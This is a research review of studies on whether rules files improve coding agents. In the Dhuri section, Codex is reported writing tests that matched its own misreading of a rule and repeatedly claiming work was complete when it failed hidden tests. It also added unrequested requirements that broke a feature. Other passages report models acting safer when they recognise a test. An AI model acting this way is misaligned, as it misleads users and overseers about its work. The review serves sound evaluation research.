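The serious problem is with interpreting Codex's large drop in score. One rule in the file told agents to require a special key on requests that a customer's software might send twice, to prevent duplicate payments. Codex applied the rule to parts of the program that the tasks had not mentioned, and the hidden tests never sent the key. Dhuri concedes that the file's wording supports Codex's reading. The low score therefore partly reflects a disagreement about what the rules meant, and does not show that Codex became worse at programming.

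Using a language model as the grader adds another bias, because it may reward answers for using the code's vocabulary. İşcan's judge gave 10 of 20 points for substance to an answer that contained only Popperian labels. The judge was also highly consistent when it rescored the same work, so consistency alone doesn't show that a judge measures the right thing. Under line 3 of the invented code, an agent might write "verified" more often, and a judge could reward the word even if the agent had verified nothing.

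### Wording and the recognition of tests

Testing a single prompt measures the effect of only one wording. Parikh asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as renting or buying a home, and sometimes added "right?" to the end of a statement. Adding the word raised agreement by up to 32 points in one model and lowered it by up to 32 in another. These were short questions rather than agent tasks, so rules files may be less sensitive to wording. Still, a developer whose behavioural code fails a test should try a few paraphrases before giving up on the idea behind it, and a researcher should also vary the neutral text.

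Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Each score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A question that brought out this ability in one model could work hardly better than chance in another, so a model that fails to identify a test when asked one way may still be able to when asked differently.

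A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour in response. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between the two in open models, though it studied the change in behaviour closely in just one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. It cites one study in which models' explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which training on descriptions of tests made models score as safer even though they made no such remarks.

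An agent's recognition that it is being tested may affect every arm equally, but it biases a comparison between prompts if the code itself makes the situation look more like a test, which a list of strict prohibitions could plausibly do. Even an equal effect can hide a real benefit. An agent that suspects a test may avoid deleting files in every arm, so the researcher sees no effect from a rule that would have mattered in ordinary use. An experiment on real users' work, like the one in VS Code, largely avoids this, but it has no hidden tests to check whether the agent's work was correct.

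## Whether rules files raise task completion

Several research teams have run coding agents on the same tasks with and without a rules file. In most tests, the file made little difference to the share of tasks the agents solved, and in one it made one agent much worse. Some files saved time but showed no sign of improving results.

These tests are only partial evidence about behavioural codes, because real rules files mix rules of conduct with facts about the project. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular software projects and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. On average, 52.6% of the statements in a project's files were rules, 29.8% descriptions, and 17.6% references such as commands and pointers to other documents. About 79% of the projects with files had at least one rule on the agent's own behaviour, and about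 half included an instruction to verify work before declaring it done. A language model sorted the statements, and a human reviewer agreed with its split between rules and descriptions about 82% of the time.

### No file, a generated file or a developer's file

Gloaguen, Raychev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the tests in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no rules files, and 138 new tasks they built from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written such files.

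The 138 new tasks came from 5,694 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Many had vague descriptions and no usable tests, so a language model wrote a detailed task description and hidden tests for each one. The researchers read every task and loosened the tests for 25, for instance where a test required one exact error message.

Each of four agents attempted every task once in each arm. In the generated arm, the agent first ran its own start-up command, which examines the project and writes a rules file. Many developers rely on such commands. Zarzycki found traces of one in 15.8% of projects with rules files, which may be an undercount because some tools leave no trace. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

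| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated | New tasks, developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3 30B | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
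| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Generated files lowered the average completion rate by about half a percentage point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by 1.8 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37). Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). All three changes could easily be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The 95% interval for developers' files, estimated from the p-value, runs from roughly −1 to +6 points.

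Agents solved 4.2 percentage points more of the new tasks with the developer's file than with a generated one (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues describe this gap as 7%, which is the relative difference. It was the only significant difference among four comparisons, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

The weakest model gained 7.9 points from developers' files, while the strongest lost 2.9. This is only weak evidence that stronger models need fewer rules, because each score has a standard error of about four points.

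Gloaguen and colleagues have reworded their paper's abstract. In an early version, they stated that rules files tend to reduce success. In the abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they reported "no improvement" and concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. In the latest version, they say that the files do not generally improve success but are useful for specifying non-standard coding practices. The data support this milder conclusion better than the original one.

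The rise in cost is much better established. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and by 23% on the new tasks. Developers' files added about three steps per task and raised the cost by an average of about 19% across the four agents.

### Followed instructions, but no more solved tasks

The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned `uv`, a program that manages Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Agents with a rules file also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 used about 20% more reasoning tokens with developers' files. This extra work raised costs but turned few, if any, failures into successes.

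One reason may be that the files contained information the agents could find for themselves. Most generated files and eight of the 12 files written by developers included an overview of the project. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it touched a file that the real fix had changed, and found that overviews did not meaningfully reduce that number. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer because it searched for the rules file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

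To test this explanation, the researchers deleted all the other documentation from the projects and reran three of the agents. Generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than files written by developers. A generated file may therefore help a poorly documented project more than the main results suggest, which could also explain why some developers report good experiences with these files.

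Another experiment came closer to measuring the effect of rules about conduct. The researchers removed the section about testing from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. The cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and by 16% on SWE-bench Lite. The success rate fell from 68.1% to 66.7% on the new tasks and rose from 54.4% to 57.7% on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was significant. Much of the extra testing was probably unnecessary for these tasks. But these sections also contain facts, such as the command that runs the tests, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of instructions to test.

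### Faster work on small changes

An earlier study seemed to show that rules files help. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 merged pull requests from 10 projects, each with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 16.58%, from 2,925 to 2,440.

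These results do not contradict the finding that rules files leave success rates unchanged, because an agent can finish sooner without being right more often. Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the changes were correct, but they looked at 50 outputs to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt at the task.

The two studies seem to disagree about the amount of work, partly because they counted different things. A typical run in Lulla and colleagues' study used about 117,000 input tokens, some forty times its output. With the file, median input rose by 3.4%, while the median total barely changed. Since the bill covers both input and output, it can rise even when output falls.

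Codex took more steps with a rules file in Gloaguen and colleagues' study but finished faster with one in Lulla and colleagues' study, possibly because the tasks differed. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, from projects whose AGENTS.md described the software's conventions, architecture and purpose. They suggest that such a file spares the agent some exploration. Gloaguen and colleagues looked for that saving on their own tasks and did not find it, so the explanation is still a guess.

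A smaller experiment shows one way a file can save time without improving the result. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) included a compiler project, opshin, whose AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run. With it, the average fell to 2.44, and the agent chose narrower tests more often. The average run took 2,066 seconds with the warning and 2,689 without it. The comparison covers only five tasks and could be chance, but the mechanism is plausible, since the warning gave the agent a fact about the project that it could otherwise have learned only by waiting for the suite to run.

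### Failures of skill

Khatri designed the experiment to settle the apparent disagreement between the two earlier studies. He or she tested two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code attempted only 15 of the tasks because of cost. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times in each of the three arms, which gave 288 scored runs. In the third arm, the agent received a short hint that it could consult a set of reference pages about the project.

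| Arm | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages on request | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Neither agent's results differed significantly between arms. Khatri concludes that any effect is probably below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. These limits look too tight, because in Khatri's simulation an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most of the 17 tasks could not show a difference between arms, because the agent always passed or always failed them in every arm. On the four tasks chosen because Codex sometimes solved them, it passed 7 of 12 runs without a file and 5 of 12 in each of the other arms.

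Khatri's explanation of why the agents failed is more useful than their scores. Khatri examined attempts that had failed only one to four hidden tests, where one more piece of information seemed most likely to help. In a compiler task, the agent built the whole optimisation requested but introduced a bug. In another, it knew from the existing code which arguments to reject but connected the check incorrectly. In a third, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in design and implementation, which no fact in an AGENTS.md file would have supplied.

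Khatri then reran two of these tasks with both agents, three times in each condition. The file did not turn a consistent failure into a success for either agent. Claude Code solved the login task in two of three runs without a file, one of three with the file, and none of three with the reference pages.

This diagnosis is convincing about facts but less so about conduct. An agent that habitually tested unusual inputs might have caught the compiler bug without knowing more about the project. The files in the experiment were mainly style guides, architectural notes and conventions for handling errors, so the experiment did little to test whether a rule to try unusual inputs would help.

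Khatri also suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because they used different agents. The same task can be too easy for one agent and informative for another. For example, Claude Code passed one task in all nine runs, while Codex passed it in six. On another task, Claude Code passed four of nine runs and Codex passed none. This matters for choosing tasks, but it does not explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues' agents as Claude-family agents, but only one of the four ran a Claude model, and two ran in Codex, the agent Lulla and colleagues used.

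### A clash between two rules

Dhuri's study comes closest of these experiments to testing a behavioural code. Most of the rules in its 278-word file were about writing secure and correct code, and a few were about interpreting the task. Dhuri compared this file with no file and with a neutral file of almost the same length.

The agents worked on 20 small web applications that Dhuri had written, each with about 60 to 120 lines in its main file. The applications dealt with payments, claims, scheduling and access control. Each had three tasks, done in order, and 5 to 12 hidden tests by the last task. Claude Code attempted all 20 applications and the other agents about 12 each. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed after the last task.

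| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| All agents | 98.2% | 90.9% | 97.0% |

Dhuri compared the same agent on the same application with and without the rules file, and found that the file lowered the score by 7.7 points (95% interval 2.6 to 13.4). When Codex is excluded, the drop is only 1.3 points and could be due to chance.

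Codex's score collapsed because two of the rules conflicted. One required an idempotency key with any request that might be sent twice, and gave payments as an example. The other required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. A further line told the agent to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement that was consistent with the task, but also not to invent scope.

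One task was to add a way to issue access keys to users of the application. The task description did not mention idempotency, but somebody could send a request for an access key twice, so on a strict reading the first rule applied. Codex made the program require an idempotency key for every such request. The hidden tests followed the task description and sent requests without an idempotency key, and only one of the three tests passed. The next two tasks built on the same code and inherited the problem.

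Codex then reported that it had implemented the feature and that "All 17 tests pass." The tests it ran did pass, but it had written some of them to match its own misreading of the rules, so those tests could not detect the mistake.

Across its 36 tasks with the rules file, Codex reported 11 times that its work was complete when the work failed more than half of the hidden tests. No agent did this on these applications without a file or with the neutral one. The 11 reports reflect about four separate misreadings, because they came from only four applications and later tasks inherited the first mistake.

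These reports would have satisfied line 3 of the invented code, which asks for evidence such as test output. In the message about access keys, the agent even mentioned the new requirement, but it did not say that the task hadn't asked for it. A user would have needed to notice one phrase in a confident summary to see that existing software could no longer use the feature. A rule telling the agent to list anything it had added beyond the request would address this failure more directly than a rule asking for evidence.

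The other three agents had the same two rules and followed the task. Dhuri ran each application only once per arm and used one version of each agent, so we don't know how often Codex would make the same choice. Dhuri accepts that the idempotency rule could be better worded, and a clearer exception might have prevented the whole loss. But a developer who tested this file with Claude Code would not have seen the problem with Codex. Dhuri cites a similar result from Xu and Wu, who gave agents out-of-date rules files. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those 20.

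The rules file raised Claude Code's cost per application by about 4%, no more than the neutral file did. Codex used roughly 24,000 more tokens with the rules file than with the neutral one, on a base of about 292,000. The agents attempted forbidden actions too rarely to show whether the rules restrained them.

### Guidance tuned on practice bugs

*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) is the one clear counter-example among the recent studies. In it, guidance raised a small open model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 25.5% to 33.0%, averaged over four trials.

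They began with a generated file that summarised the project's structure and gave general advice, such as reproducing a failure before editing. This file alone gave 28.3%. A language model then invented ten practice bugs for the project, tried to fix each one using the file, judged the attempts, and revised the file to address what had gone wrong. It repeated the process three to five times per project, without using the benchmark's own tasks.

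Much of the added text was about conduct. Of the 104 lines the process added across 12 projects, 47% described procedures and 23% set standards for the output, including "Show actual test output, not fabricated summaries." The other 30% described the project's structure.

With the tuned guidance, the agent produced a patch that the benchmark could evaluate for 14.5 percentage points more of the issues. The share of those patches that were correct stayed at about 59%. Shepard and Albrecht think the guidance helped the agent find the right file. Whether or not they are right, the gain came from attempts that would otherwise have produced nothing usable, which is the kind of failure that supporters of behavioural codes expect written instructions to prevent.

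The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had much more room to improve than a frontier model would. The researchers also limited its context to 16,000 tokens, so wasted searches did more harm. The tuned files were 63% longer than the first drafts, and the researchers did not compare them with neutral text of equal length. When they tried a second small model, it could not sustain the tuning process, and guidance tuned for one model disrupted the other's work. The result is good evidence that text developed from a model's own failures can help that model, but it does not show that a typical hand-written file would.

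### What a hidden test cannot reward

Some null results are weaker evidence against rules files than others. Dhuri's agents wrote small programs and passed 98.2% of the hidden tests without a rules file. Even perfect rules could have added less than two percentage points, while bad rules could have lowered the score much further, so the experiment could detect harm far more easily than benefit. Dhuri also looked for specific kinds of bug that the rules forbade and found none in any arm, so the agents were already avoiding them without the rules.

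Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks left much more room for improvement, since agents without a file failed between 27% and 54% of the new ones. The detailed task descriptions may have already supplied what a rules file would add. When the researchers rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same style, GPT-5.2's success without a file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. But generated files had not helped GPT-5.2 with the original, vaguer descriptions either, where it scored 54.9% with them and 57.0% without. This makes their result the strongest evidence against a large average benefit, at least for generated files and for models that are now about a year old.

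Hidden tests also don't measure much of what developers write rules files for. A project that has standardised on `uv` benefits when agents use it, but an agent that uses another package manager gets the same score if its code works. Zarzycki reports that more than a third of projects with rules about commit messages, the short notes that accompany each saved change, require a particular format. Other projects ask for a test plan with each pull request. An agent could follow all of these rules without raising its score on any of the benchmarks here.

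The same goes for rules that prevent damage, such as line 4 of the invented code, which requires the agent to ask before deleting anything. A developer could reasonably keep that rule even if it slightly lowered the completion rate.

The evidence suggests that an ordinary rules file raises task completion by at most a few percentage points on average, and that an ambiguous rule can lower a particular agent's completion rate by far more. The evidence is less informative about behavioural codes in the strict sense, because none of the four main studies kept the project facts the same in both arms and changed only the rules of conduct. A developer would need that comparison before deciding whether to keep a line such as "Write a plan before making the first change."

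## Whether the content of the rules matters or only their presence

Zhang and colleagues came closer than the earlier tests to isolating rules of conduct. They compared different sets of rules in the same agent and concentrated on rules that could apply to any project. They concluded that a rules file helps an agent finish tasks almost regardless of its content, but also that prohibitions help and positive instructions harm. The data for both conclusions are weak, and the two are hard to reconcile because the second would make the content of each line important.

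### Seven rules files and one baseline

All the experiments used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, the agent attempted the 58 selected SWE-bench Verified tasks once in each of eight arms, which differed only in their CLAUDE.md file. "Helped" and "hurt" count the tasks with better and worse results, respectively, than in the run without rules, and p comes from McNemar's test.

| Rules file | Tasks solved | Helped / hurt | p |
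|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | | |
| Three public files drawn at random | 63.8% | 12 / 4 | 0.077 |
| Hand-written best practices | 63.8% | 14 / 6 | 0.115 |
| Popular public rules | 60.3% | 18 / 12 | 0.361 |
| Rules for the wrong kind of software | 58.6% | 15 / 10 | 0.424 |
| Rules for the right kind of software | 56.9% | 11 / 7 | 0.481 |
| The popular rules with sentences shuffled | 56.9% | 13 / 9 | 0.523 |
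| Public files written as CLAUDE.md from the start | 56.9% | 15 / 11 | 0.556 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call context priming, in which any structured text about how to work makes the model more careful and the particular instructions add little. They cite two findings from 2022 in support. Min and colleagues found that models benefit more from the format of worked examples than from their content, and Webson and Pavlick found that irrelevant prompts could work as well as relevant ones.

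No single file beat the baseline by a significant margin, so the claim that rules help rests on all seven having done better than the baseline. If none of the files had any effect, each of the eight arms would be equally likely to come last, so the baseline would do so 12.5% of the time. Treating the comparisons as seven independent coin tosses would give a probability of only 0.8% (0.5^7), but they are not independent because they share the same 58 baseline runs. A test of all eight arms together also found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.70).

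The baseline runs in the first experiment seem to have been unlucky. In the second experiment, which had the same number of tasks, the same agent without rules solved six more tasks, or 60.3%. The seven rules files averaged 59.6%, so they show no benefit over this second baseline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the baselines and attribute part of it to variation between runs. They describe the 60.3% as an average over three runs, but the experiment's total of 1,102 runs is enough for only one.

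In a later experiment, the agent solved fewer tasks with rules than without them. It solved between 68.6% and 74.3% of 35 tasks in five runs without rules, and 65.7% with a curated set of 18 rules. Priming may be a real effect, but these experiments don't establish that rules help, which is what priming is supposed to explain.

### From no rules to fifty

The second experiment tested 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 rules, with three random selections at each size above zero. Average completion stayed between 59% and 67%, and the agent did slightly better with 50 rules (66.7%) than with none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers need not prune their files aggressively.

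If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for the effect of 50 rules ranges from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 21. A collapse is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that longer files can cost more to run even when they do no harm.

When the file held a single rule, the completion rate varied by up to 17 points depending on the rule. Zhang and colleagues describe the choice of rules as the main source of variation, which fits poorly with their view that content hardly matters. But chance could explain much of the variation, because the best and worst of three identical runs on 58 tasks would typically differ by about 11 points.

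### The reward-shaping analogy

To predict which rules should help, the researchers borrowed an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Designers sometimes add small bonuses for progress, but a badly chosen bonus can teach the program to collect bonuses instead of finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a bonus of the form

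F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the best strategy unchanged. Here Φ scores how promising a state is, s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount on future reward. With γ = 1, a program that leaves a state and returns to it loses exactly as much bonus as it gains, so it cannot profit from going in circles.

Zhang and colleagues compare rules that depend on the situation, such as "if tests fail, fix the root cause", with these safe bonuses. They compare rules that always apply, such as "write clear code", with the bonuses that can distort behaviour. The match is loose, because a bonus can depend on the state and still distort the strategy if it does not have the required form. The researchers call the analogy a metaphor and use it to make three predictions:

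- Rules about tools and process should help more than rules about style or architecture.
- Rules that always apply should do more and more harm as they accumulate.
- The effect of two rules together should equal the sum of their separate effects.

The experiment on rule counts contradicted the second prediction. To test the first, the experimenters gave the agent ten rules of one type at a time. It solved 63.8% of tasks with process rules, 62.1% with a mixture, 60.3% with safety rules, 56.9% with style rules and 53.4% with architecture rules. The order is roughly as predicted, but the best and worst results differ by only six tasks out of 58, and differences this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.55). Process rules, which mostly tell the agent to do something, also scored slightly above safety rules, which mostly forbid something, contrary to the title of the paper, *Guardrails Beat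 Guidance*.

The third prediction had mixed results. Three of five pairs of rules had roughly additive effects. In one of the other pairs, the first rule alone lowered completion from 71.4% to 54.3%, and adding the second brought it back to 71.4%. But each figure comes from only 35 runs, and an estimate of an interaction, which combines four such figures, can have a standard error of about 15 points, so the apparent interactions may be noise.

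### Removing one rule at a time

The finding in the title comes from the fourth experiment. The researchers removed each of the 18 curated rules in turn and reran the 35 tasks. They called a rule helpful or harmful if removing it changed the completion rate by more than five percentage points, or at least two tasks.

| Rule | Form | Effect of including it | Net tasks | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | Prohibition | +20.0 points | +7 | 0.016 |
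| Do not install new dependencies | Prohibition | +8.6 | +3 | 0.508 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | Prohibition | +5.7 | +2 | 0.688 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Directive | −8.6 | −3 | 0.508 |
| Handle edge cases | Directive | −11.4 | −4 | 0.289 |
| Read the existing tests | Directive | −14.3 | −5 | 0.227 |
| Follow the existing code style | Directive | −14.3 | −5 | 0.180 |

The other 11 rules changed the result by at most one task. They included two prohibitions, one against unrequested documentation and formatting changes and one against changing the build configuration.

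Three prohibitions and four directives would separate this cleanly by chance once in 35 times (p = 0.029). That figure depends on the five-point threshold. At seven points the third prohibition drops out and p rises to 0.067, and at ten points p is 0.25. A test on effect sizes, with no threshold, gives a p of about 0.13. Zhang and colleagues report all of this and call the pattern suggestive, although they state it more firmly in their abstract.

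The evidence that directives do harm is weaker than the evidence that prohibitions help. Thirteen of the 18 rules were directives, counting one that combined both forms. The four harmful rules were all directives, but four rules picked at random would all be directives 23% of the time. The three helpful rules were all prohibitions, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, but two of them were classed as helpful because of a difference of two or three tasks.

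The rule against refactoring is the best evidence in the study that content matters. Without it, the agent failed seven tasks it had solved with the full set of rules, and it solved no new ones. The result would not be statistically significant after correcting for 18 tests, and as the largest of 18 noisy estimates, it probably overstates the effect. But an effect makes sense on this benchmark, where an unnecessary change can break a test that already passed. If the effect is real, priming cannot explain it, because the other 17 rules were still in the file.

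The three helpful prohibitions all told the agent to limit its changes, so they may have worked because of what they advised rather than because they were phrased as prohibitions. The directive "Make minimal, targeted changes" gives similar advice, and the agent solved only one fewer task without it, perhaps because the prohibitions already gave the same advice. A fair test of prohibitions against directives would express the same advice in both forms.

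The researchers also applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent normally solved. The agent failed at least two tasks under 14 of the 18 rules, but it also failed two when it repeated the tasks without rules. At that failure rate, even if no rule had any effect, the agent would fail at least two tasks under about 11 of the rules and at least four under about two. It actually failed four tasks under three rules, including the rule against new dependencies, which had ranked second among the helpful rules.

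### Irrelevant text in other experiments

Zhang and colleagues suggested that later work test for priming by replacing the whole file with a sentence such as "follow best practices". The token-budget experiment by Nabi and colleagues is similar. Adding a neutral sentence that contained no advice raised the success rate by 7.2 points (95% interval 4.0 to 10.5). Under a tighter budget, the model succeeded in 61.5% of runs with the sentence and 57.4% without it.

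This is the best outside support for priming, although it comes from a small open model, short repairs and one neutral wording. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) argues more generally that unrelated instructions are a control rather than a harmless placebo.

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on short programming and data tasks, with and without three irrelevant skill documents of the same length as the relevant ones, and found no benefit from the irrelevant text. Three models' scores hardly changed over roughly 500 tasks each. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87% of 1,979 tasks without the documents and 84% with them. The other three models already solved at least 93%, so they had little room to improve. All four answered in a single pass rather than working as agents.

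The same study included tasks that depended on invented conventions, such as an unusual checksum. No model solved any of these without the document describing the convention, while with it each model solved between 72% and 100%. Priming alone could not produce that result. However, the documents supplied facts the models could not have guessed, which rules of conduct rarely do.

For conduct, the clearest contrast is still in Dhuri's experiment. Codex's score collapsed with the rules file but not with neutral text of almost the same length, so the content of the rules caused the collapse.

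### When different content gives different results

Jiang and colleagues also found that one public, hand-written rules file did much more harm in one agent harness than in another. In a simple agent running GPT-5 mini, the file cut the share of short Python problems solved from 95% to 68%, while automatically evolved rules raised that share to 99%. In OpenHands, a fuller open-source agent, the same model scored 97% without rules, 96% with the public file and 98% with evolved rules.

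Solutions can also differ when completion rates are equal. In the ten repetitions with GPT-4.1 mini, the public file left the pass rate at about 50% but lengthened the average correct solution from 32.5 lines to 44.9. The extra length might matter a great deal to a team that has to maintain the code.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compared useful and harmful skills on the same subjects. GPT-5.5 wrote the skills in pairs, and the researchers gave them to another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on 30 tasks in AppWorld. It solved 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones. The sample is small and the study gives no usable margin of error, but the gap between the two kinds of skill is larger than any difference in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment.

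A rule can also change a specific choice when a control rule does not. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studied agents that inherited notes from earlier work and could check only a few of them. Across six models, a rule about what to check raised the share of correct choices from 0.3% to 43.7%, while a version with complete information added 98.3 points and a matched control rule added none. The rule directly addressed a narrow choice, whereas a line such as "write clear code" gives a programming agent much less to act on.

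An average can hide strong effects in opposite directions. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes a rule that told an agent to check that each name in a note matched one contact before requesting a payment. Its average effect was close to zero (−0.03). On tasks about shared expenses, where names were ambiguous, the estimated effect was +0.50. On tasks involving only one application, it was −0.67, because the agent wasted effort looking up contacts it did not need. If Zhang and colleagues' curated and random files each contained rules like this, the files could have scored the same even though their content mattered.

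### Prohibitions, conditions and reasons

Zhang and colleagues advise developers not to spend effort on wording, because "presence beats phrasing". Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested wording directly. They took 86 of the tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues had built and added one rule to the end of each project's own rules file. It was the rule that McMillan had used, to mark every new or changed function with the comment `# @tracked`. They wrote it in four ways:

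- **Direct:** add the comment to every function you add or modify.
- **With a reason:** the same, "because our code-audit system uses this marker".
- **Conditional:** if you add or modify a function, add the comment.
- **Prohibitive:** never add or modify a function without the comment.

Each agent ran three times for each combination of task and wording. A run counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment.

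| Agent and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The prohibition was never the best wording, and with Sonnet 5 compliance was 54 points lower than with the direct instruction. This does not contradict the finding about refactoring, because "never modify a function without the comment" uses a double negative to require an action, while "do not refactor unrelated code" forbids one. Tsuchida and colleagues also measured compliance rather than task completion. Their result suggests that required actions should be stated directly, but it gives no reason to avoid prohibiting things the agent should not do.

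*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why negative constraints backfire. It tested single-word answers from one model with 7 billion parameters, so it is poor evidence about agents.

Agents followed the conditional wording of a rule less often than the direct wording wherever wording made a significant difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents can overlook a conditional rule because they must first notice that its condition applies. The reward-shaping analogy is a reason to prefer rules tied to a situation, but such a rule can only help if the agent recognises the situation.

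Giving a reason made no difference with Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points with Sonnet 5 and raised it by 14 points with GPT-OSS-120B. Anthropic's advice to explain the purpose of a request may still be sound, because a purpose could help most in cases that no rule covers, and an instruction to add a comment needs no interpretation. The study also tried only one sentence per style and one reason, so a different reason might have worked better with Sonnet 5.

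Some arguments for explaining rules to agents rest on an analogy with people. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which employees follow rules more reliably once they have internalised them, and proposes that agents should reason about their rules before each important action. It compares the language model to a brain and the context window to working memory, but concedes that a model does not internalise rules and reads them afresh each time. Research on employees is therefore very weak evidence about whether explaining a rule will help an agent follow it.

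*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which 74% of directives in rules files included no reason. The paper also reports that developers mostly change their rules to correct an agent's errors, usually by adding a prohibition.

The strength of the verb can also matter. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared words such as "must", "should" and "recommend". GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 complied almost every time whichever word was used, while compliance by Grok and DeepSeek fell sharply when the wording was weaker than a command. Developers therefore have little reason to use "should" for a mandatory rule.

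### Specific rules and broad principles

A specific rule is easier to follow and to check. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a chat agent that helped people reflect on their experiences. In one of two studies, 72% of its replies kept to a limit of two sentences. The agent was also instructed not to be overly agreeable, but it validated what the user had said in roughly a third of its turns. A rule like this requires a judgement at every turn, and it may also conflict with habits from training.

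Stating a rule precisely does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested three models with prompts that included the exact decision rule for a poker strategy. The rule did not reliably make any of them follow the strategy more often than other prompts did. It may have been hard for the models to apply, which is not a problem with a marker comment.

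Broad principles can also change behaviour without lowering task completion. *CoSec* (2026) tested a prompt that told agents to preserve a community's boundaries, distrust unauthorised flows of information and avoid disclosing protected content. It ran the same model in two harnesses over 208 scenarios.

| Harness | Violations, without → with the prompt | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with |
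|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 82.7% → 58.7% | 91.3% → 94.7% |
| Hermes | 96.2% → 96.2% | 98.6% → 100.0% |

The principles reduced violations in OpenClaw but had no effect in the other harness, where early refusals could weaken after repeated requests. Even in OpenClaw, the agent sometimes repeated protected details while refusing to share them. A specific rule against including those details in a refusal might have helped, but someone would have had to foresee the problem.

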